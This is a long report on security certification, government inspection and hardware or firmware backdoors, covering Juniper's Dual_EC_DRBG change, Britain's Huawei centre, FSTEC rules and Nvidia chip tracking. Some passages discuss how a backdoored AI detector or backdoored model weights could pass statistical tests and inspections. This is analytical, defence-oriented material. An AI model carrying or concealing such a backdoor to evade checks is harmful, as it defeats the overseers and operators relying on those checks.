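NIST's list of validated products showed Dual_EC_DRBG in dozens of commercial software libraries, although by 2013 most cryptographers had assumed for years that nobody used it. For this kind of validation, a laboratory gives the software a set of starting values and compares its output with the correct answers. A faithful implementation with the suspect points would pass, but a library whose vendor had replaced *Q* with a point generated more safely would produce different numbers and fail. According to the Wikipedia article, vendors could get validation under FIPS 140-2, the US standard for cryptographic modules, only if they used the original points.

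The tests confirmed that vendors had correctly implemented the design that people suspected. Common Criteria evaluations can have the same problem, because Patel reports that the American scheme requires a NIST validation certificate for every claimed algorithm that NIST tests. A protection profile that named a detection tool for AI models would carry the same risk, because evaluators would not have to check whether the tool's author had left a gap.

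### The changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) describes two changes by unknown attackers. One was an ordinary backdoor in the password check, which gave remote access to anyone who knew the secret. The other replaced the *Q* in Juniper's copy of Dual_EC_DRBG. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues) explains that the new *Q* allowed attackers to decrypt private network traffic from a recording alone.

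Juniper had known about the concerns and taken two precautions. It used its own *Q* instead of the NSA's, and it meant to pass the output through a second, trusted generator before anyone could see it. Schneier on Security's *Back Door in Juniper Firewalls* quotes the company's assurance that this arrangement should not be vulnerable.

Neither precaution worked. Cryptography Engineering (2015), the blog of the cryptographer Matthew Green, notes that Juniper could have generated its *Q* in a way that proved nobody knew the matching secret, but that there is no evidence it did. CIO reports that an independent researcher, Willem Pinckaers, then found a mistake in the code that should have passed the output to the second generator. The mistake exposed the firewalls' raw Dual_EC_DRBG output. The attackers only needed to change the constant, because the rest of the weakness was already there.

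Green also wrote, in a thread reposted as *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, that Juniper's public certification documents listed a different algorithm and didn't mention Dual_EC_DRBG. If so, a laboratory could have tested the listed generator, found it correct and never examined Dual_EC_DRBG. That would be an example of the problem with vendor-supplied documents, though Juniper was itself a victim.

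### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

Security economists blame many failures on incentives. Patel summarises work by Anderson and Fuloria (2009) and by Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), who point out that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Reports from lenient and demanding laboratories lead to the same certificate, but a lenient laboratory is likely to be quicker and cheaper. The detailed report is confidential, so buyers can't tell which products passed the harder examination and have no reason to pay more for them. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose defects only the seller knows about.

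The clearest example is a certified device on which shoppers enter their card PINs. Researchers defeated it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. A laboratory with a strong reason to look for cheap attacks would probably have thought of this one. Patel argues that commercial pressure matters most in the vulnerability analysis, where evaluators have the most discretion.

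Vendors can also influence an evaluation by limiting what it covers. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera whose certification report included the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. They infer that nobody tested the camera's network interface, the part an attacker would most likely try. They consider it a conflict of interest for vendors to pay the laboratories, because this encourages laboratories to pass products that should fail.

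Incentives explain the other cases less well. Infineon sells security chips to banks and governments, so it had good reason to want flaws such as ROCA found early. Experts who could read the code missed the EUCLEAK flaw because the attack was new. The problem with Dual_EC_DRBG was in the standard itself, so a laboratory paid by buyers would have run the same tests and reached the same verdict.

None of this work compares laboratories paid by vendors with those paid by buyers, so nobody knows how much a different arrangement would help. A government can take over part of the examination, as Britain did with Huawei's equipment.

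### What evaluations probably prevent

The public record is biased against certification because it contains only the flaws that evaluators missed. Patel writes that the search for known vulnerabilities reliably catches flaws inherited from old software libraries if the vendor supplies an honest list of components. A vendor that expects a laboratory to attack its chip also has a reason to add protection beforehand. Stricter evaluation correlates with milder flaws, which is consistent with these benefits, but the correlation is modest, and vendors who choose strict evaluations may be more careful anyway. A proper test would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. The closest evidence in the study is that the most common types of flaw in certified products, such as buffer overflows, are also common in open-source software.

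Certification may also make attacks harder, but their difficulty varies. EUCLEAK required physical access, special equipment and long preparation, and Roche advises people to keep using the affected products because the alternatives without a secure chip are worse. ROCA let anyone break a 1,024-bit key remotely for less than $100.

The documents have been useful after failures. Roche used public certification reports to work out which families of Infineon chips contained the library. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues used the same kind of report to identify cards similar to the chip in Google's Titan login key, then practised on those cards before attacking the chip. Finding certificates of similar products took them between half a day and a day, while Janovsky and colleagues needed 15 minutes with their tool. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's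 security agency, the BSI, had to be recertified with corrected software. BSI's *Zertifizierte Produkte* lists new certificates for Infineon TPMs from October 2024, about five weeks after Roche published.

Certified products may also look worse than others because researchers study them more. A flaw in a chip used for passports and bank cards brings more attention than a flaw in an obscure device, and the published documents help researchers choose a target. However, nobody has measured how much effort researchers spend on each kind of product, and the secrecy around smartcards makes them harder to study.

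### From honest mistakes to planted functions

Infineon's evaluators could read the real source code, and the company corrected its mistakes when outsiders reported them. The evaluators still missed one flaw for about five years and another for 14, though nobody had hidden either. Evaluators are likely to miss more when someone is working against them.

Some planted functions would still be easier to recognise than an honest mistake. A secret password in a login routine has no innocent purpose, so a reviewer who reads that line will probably understand it, but an expert could read Infineon's ECDSA code many times without noticing that it leaks. The two changes at Juniper show both possibilities, since one added a secret password and the other replaced one long number with another.

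A trigger would also defeat the method that exposed ROCA. Every key from Infineon's library had the same pattern, so the researchers could find it in any large collection of them. If the library had produced weak keys only for cards with certain serial numbers, they could have tested thousands of keys from other cards and found nothing wrong.

The size of an AI accelerator makes the grid company's position worse. Roche explains that makers of security chips keep the hardware and software simple so that there is less to attack and audit. An accelerator's evaluators would have far more to read than the evaluators of Infineon's library had.

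## Governments that inspect imported technology

A government that distrusts a foreign supplier can demand more than certification requires. It can insist on seeing source code, choose which products its experts examine, and keep examining new versions for as long as the equipment is in use. Britain did all of this with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, and published the results each year.

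### Britain's centre for Huawei equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government, not a statute. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. The staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, chaired the oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

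This arrangement avoided two weaknesses of ordinary certification, because Huawei did not choose the examiners from among competing laboratories or decide which products they examined. The NCSC set priorities with the centre and British telephone operators, and wanted every relevant product evaluated afresh at least every two years. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019. It also examined whole networks as operators had built them, which a certificate for a single product would not cover.

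The centre still depended on Huawei for its material. In 2020, Huawei was late delivering six of nine requested pieces of hardware, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products that year, and the board objected. The board found that neither problem had undermined the centre's independence, and Ernst & Young, which audited that independence every year, reached a similar conclusion.

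### Matching the source code to the shipped software

An operator learns little from a review of source code unless its equipment runs that code. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file a device runs. A dishonest vendor could give examiners clean source code and ship a binary built from different code.

The centre therefore tried to establish "binary equivalence" by compiling Huawei's source code itself and comparing the result with the binary Huawei had released. The two files can differ, for instance because a compiler may write the date into its output, but somebody has to explain every difference.

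Huawei supplied four products for this test, and the centre, which had been open for eight years, was still struggling with them at the end of 2018. Some of Huawei's compilers and related tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some produced different output from the same input. The centre couldn't recreate many of the computer set-ups in which Huawei built its software. It had managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that it could not be confident that the reviewed code was the code running in British networks.

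The results improved after that. The centre verified eight builds in 2019, and in 2020 Huawei again provided eight that met the NCSC's expectations. Huawei also promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But the board's 2020 report still described each match as a special project instead of a routine result of how Huawei built its software.

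In 2019, Britain's four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, which made the centre's work harder because it had to analyse each one.

Binary equivalence shows only that the vendor has not kept a second, secret version of the source code. The reviewers must still find anything hidden in the version they have, and the board pointed out that a match does not show whether the code is secure.

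### Limited assurance

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were serious, including memory errors in software that outsiders could reach, weak cryptography and factory-set passwords. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to the network. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major problem in the process, and the NCSC told the company to rewrite the code completely.

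In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board advised that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. Two years later it could offer "only limited assurance", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. The board repeated that verdict in its next two reports. It explained that it could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood, so the NCSC could direct repairs in an emergency.

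The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. This judgement covered only the flaws the centre had found, so it could not rule out a hidden function that the centre had missed. The board never reported a deliberate backdoor, but a deliberate flaw would be easy to hide in code with hundreds of accidental ones. If a saboteur had added a memory error, the centre would probably have reported it as careless programming.

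In May 2020, the United States tightened its trade sanctions in a way that affected chips made abroad with American technology. Huawei was already replacing American components, and the British centre that examined its equipment expected to need more staff time and skill to examine the new hardware. The NCSC worried that it could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products and advised operators to stop buying them. In July, the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. This decision did not follow from the discovery of a backdoor either. Pressure from Washington probably influenced it, but the technical argument was that Britain was losing its ability to inspect what it bought.

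### Russia's search for undeclared capabilities

Russia has written certification rules specifically about hidden functions. In 1999, the predecessor of its certification authority, FSTEC, issued guidance on "undeclared capabilities", meaning functions that a program's documentation omits or misdescribes and that could compromise the information the program handles. The guidance also defined a type of program element that is deliberately inserted and performs undocumented functions under certain conditions or for certain input data, which closely matches a backdoor with a trigger.

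The guidance set four levels of control. At the lowest level, testers checked the documents, recorded checksums, looked for missing or unnecessary source files and confirmed that the source code matched the compiled program. Stricter levels also required them to run the program and compare the paths it took with those in the source code.

This last step could help find the undocumented update command in the grid company's accelerator firmware. Ordinary tests would never take the branch that checks for the secret value, so it would show up as code that had not run. A tester could then read it and ask what it was for. But large programs contain plenty of code that rarely runs, such as routines for unusual errors, so the tester would also have many harmless branches to check.

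The same technique would not work on a neural network, because a backdoor in the weights need not occupy a separate branch.

FSTEC later moved this work into a broader system of trust levels. According to Shevtsov, an FSTEC department head, an order of July 2018 introduced the levels, and from June 2019 laboratories had to use a method for finding vulnerabilities and undeclared capabilities. The current version, FSTEC's *Information Security Requirements Establishing Trust Levels* (2020), is mandatory for security products that protect state secrets or other legally restricted information. FSTEC has published only an extract, so outsiders cannot fully compare its tests with those of Common Criteria.

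Foreign companies that want to sell security products in Russia may have to let Russian testers see their source code. In October 2017, Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let them review ArcSight, a security monitoring product that the Pentagon also used. American critics worried that the testers could learn of weaknesses in the Pentagon's defences. Britain's centre for inspecting Huawei equipment also learned of weaknesses in the products it tested. It normally told Huawei, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the telecoms operators about flaws at the same time, but in 2019 it withheld the details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei while Britain prepared to deal with it.

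### Russian rules for AI models

Russia has begun to extend its rules to AI. FSTEC's Order 117, which covers information systems of state bodies and institutions, took effect on 1 March 2026, according to ibtrans.ru (2026). In *A Method for Testing the Security of AI Systems*, Anton Basharin of the Russian firm Swordfish Security lists two of the order's points on AI. One requires protection for data, models, their parameters and the processes around them, and the other calls for statistical criteria for unreliable answers and a way of responding to them. Basharin adds that FSTEC approved a testing method in April 2026. The method contains 117 requirements across nine stages of an AI system's life and covers predictive, generative and conversational models.

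These rules therefore cover model weights, although Basharin's account comes from industry, not from FSTEC. Protecting a model's parameters should make it harder for an outsider to alter them. But a backdoored detector could meet both statistical criteria for unreliable answers and a limit on missed attacks.

A draft law would go further by requiring "trusted" models to pass security checks by federal bodies, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. In *Developing Secure Software That Implements AI Technologies*, the Russian researchers Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) argue that requirements for trusted systems must rest on existing technology. They add that people already ignore AI proposals that lack clear criteria and tools for checking compliance. A rule that a trusted model must have no backdoor would be hard to reconcile with their advice.

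### India's camera tests and China's approved products

Since 9 April 2025, CCTV cameras have had to pass security tests in an Indian laboratory before manufacturers can sell them in India. The electronics ministry made this a condition of compulsory product registration, partly because of concern about spying through Chinese cameras, but the rule applies to manufacturers from every country.

Many of the tests are similar to those in a Common Criteria evaluation. Laboratories check whether debugging ports are closed, whether the camera encrypts its traffic and whether it accepts only signed updates. Manufacturers must also provide design details down to the main chip and may have to hand over source code. These checks are well suited to finding an open port or a shared factory password, but much less suited to finding a Trojan inside a chip that the manufacturer bought from another company.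 The scheme covers cameras, not data-centre accelerators or separately supplied model weights.

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre publishes lists of basic computer products that have passed a "secure and reliable" assessment, and public bodies use the lists when they buy computers. The first list, published in December 2023, covered processors, operating systems and databases, and every product on it was Chinese. It had no category for AI accelerators, though later lists can add categories.

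Assessors examine the developer as well as the product. They consider who controls the core technology, what security safeguards exist and whether the developer can keep supplying and maintaining the product. An American processor could do badly on the last point even if the assessors were certain that it contained no hidden function, because the US government could stop its export. Since the assessment covers so much else, a chip's place on the list is weak evidence about whether anyone has planted something in it.

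### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. This is China's best-known complaint about an AI chip, and it did not come from either kind of test.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the Chinese regulator's announcement. The regulator said Nvidia's chips had been exposed as having serious security problems. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It ordered Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material. Nvidia replied that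 its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

The regulator relied on three laws covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information. They allow officials to summon a company when they find a significant risk, but the summons is not a penalty. Geopolitechs put the possible fine at no more than 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review, which could have stopped operators of critical infrastructure from buying the H20.

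The American memory-chip maker Micron had already failed such a review. The regulator opened it on 31 March 2023 and announced the result on 21 May. Some infrastructure operators had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became cautious about buying them. The regulator did not publish the technical details of its findings.

The announcement also offered no technical evidence about the H20, such as measurements of the chip, suspicious network traffic or firmware analysis, and no such evidence appears to have become public since. The stated grounds support the weaker conclusion that Nvidia could build a tracking or shutdown function if asked. That was a reasonable concern, since Nvidia also supplies the firmware updates through which it could add one later, but it did not show that the H20 had such a function.

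Nvidia would have had trouble proving its denial too, because the regulator could not have known whether the company's design documents were complete. A proper investigation would have needed the firmware source code, a way to match it to the shipped firmware, and the chip's layout to compare with images of the chip. Nvidia would probably have been reluctant to give all of that to a foreign government, and the American government might have objected.

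By late 2026, trade policy mattered more than the technical dispute. The Trump administration had allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to Chinese customers case by case. But Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

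### What the Chip Security Act would require

The American proposals that China's regulator cited have since come closer to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and a House committee passed a version of it in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the quoted text is clear enough.

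Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to provide a reliable way to check whether anyone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination, as far as existing techniques make this practical. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Regular inspections at the customer's site would qualify, so the Act wouldn't necessarily require a tracking function in every chip.

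The department would also study stronger mechanisms and could mandate them later, perhaps four years after the Act became law. A separate rule would require reports to the department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, including when somebody had tried to disable or spoof the mechanism. Rehman's main objection is that customers could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection, so inspectors should arrive at random or at short notice.

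In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course" they could track chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

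On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported the next day that the package still had to pass. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some customers

On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States must run Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring tool. CBS News reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

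TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence's agent program works with the three most recent generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips and adds attestation for the latest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The agent only reads measurements, including temperature, power use, memory errors and how busy each chip is.

Attestation does not show where a chip is, and Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will determine this during audits. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), Nvidia also has not announced when the obligation begins, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses.

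Customers can inspect part of the system themselves. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA Introduces the Fleet Intelligence Platform*, so a provider could read it, compile its own copy and avoid the problem that occupied Britain's Huawei centre for years. Nvidia states that the tool cannot switch off a chip or change how it works, according to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. A provider could check that claim for the agent by reading its code, but not for the closed firmware underneath or for Nvidia's cloud service, which receives the data.

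When the tool was optional, Jacobs thought it was unlikely to stop smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. Making it compulsory for neoclouds removes that option for companies that buy openly from Nvidia, but a smuggler who buys chips through a reseller may still never install it.

The announcement does not apply if the grid company buys its own servers. If it rents accelerators from a foreign neocloud, Nvidia may receive data about the chips running the company's intrusion detector, and the American government may use some of that data in an audit.

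### Certifying a function that a buyer doesn't want

American officials see location verification as a protection against smuggling, while Chinese officials see what may be the same code as a possible backdoor. Both sides would agree that it can reveal a chip's location to someone outside the data centre, but they disagree about who should have that information.

Certification could help with the technical part of this dispute. A protection profile for location reporting might require that the chip answer only requests with a valid signature, that it send nothing except its identity and proof of location, and that nobody can use the function to switch the chip off. A laboratory could send forged requests, record the replies and read the source code. A buyer would then have an independent description of the function, which is better than an assurance from Nvidia or a warning from a rival government.

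Before a laboratory could test a chip, someone would have to decide which behaviour counts as a threat. The Chip Security Act treats a customer who blocks or falsifies the location check as the attacker, so a profile based on that view would require the chip to prevent its owner from doing either. A profile written for a Chinese power company might instead treat any report of the chip's location to a foreign server as an attack, and require the chip to send none. A competent laboratory could test a chip against either profile, but one chip could not meet both in the same configuration.

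Documenting the function discloses it to buyers, but a grid operator may still refuse a chip that has it. Nvidia could also add a shutdown command in a later firmware release, perhaps because a new law required it, and the old certificate would not describe that command.

### Test results and the supplier's country

The United States also excludes some foreign chips without examining them. Section 5949 of a 2022 defence law bars federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. It also covers companies that the Commerce or Defense Department links to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* reports that Congress was concerned about hardware backdoors and malicious firmware. The rule proposed in February 2026 would apply the ban even to very small purchases and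 ordinary commercial products. Contractors would have to make reasonable inquiries about who made a chip, but would not have to test it.

| Case | Examiners' access | Published findings | Main basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment in Britain | Source code, hardware and operators' network designs | Hundreds of flaws; no state interference identified | Test results at first, then doubts about future inspection |
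| Security products in Russia | Source code and documents | Little technical detail | Tests, with access to the market as the reward |
| Cameras in India | Devices, design details and sometimes source code | Little technical detail | Tests, prompted by concern about Chinese suppliers |
| Micron in China | Not disclosed | A failed review, without technical details | Not possible to tell |
| Nvidia's H20 in China | Nvidia's explanation and supporting material | None | American proposals and statements about Nvidia's abilities |
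| Chinese chips in the United States | None required | None required | Ownership and country |

Of these governments, Britain gave outsiders by far the most evidence to judge, and its experience is the best argument for inspection. Operators learned about hundreds of real flaws, and by the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all the flaws the centre had reported, in line with the NCSC's expectations. A ban would have removed the flaws along with the equipment, but nobody would have learned whether the replacement was any better.

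There is also a reasonable case for judging suppliers by country. If no test can rule out a hidden function, a buyer has to consider who could have ordered one, and a government can pressure companies under its control. A country rule is easy to apply and doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. However, it excludes honest suppliers and doesn't protect against a suspect component from a trusted country. For example, an American standards body approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator with a suspected NSA backdoor.

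Governments can inspect open-weight models without asking the developers, as CAISI did when it downloaded and tested Chinese models, whereas Britain needed Huawei's agreement to see its source code. But the British reviewers received code that people had written and could read, and a model's weights include nothing equivalent.

The grid company could not set up a centre like Britain's on its own, and it might have trouble using another country's findings. Britain's centre could not benefit from analysis done abroad because the NCSC saw no evidence for Huawei's claim that its British 5G software came from a global product line. Before relying on a foreign government's review of its accelerator, the company would need to confirm that its firmware had the same hash as the version the reviewers examined.
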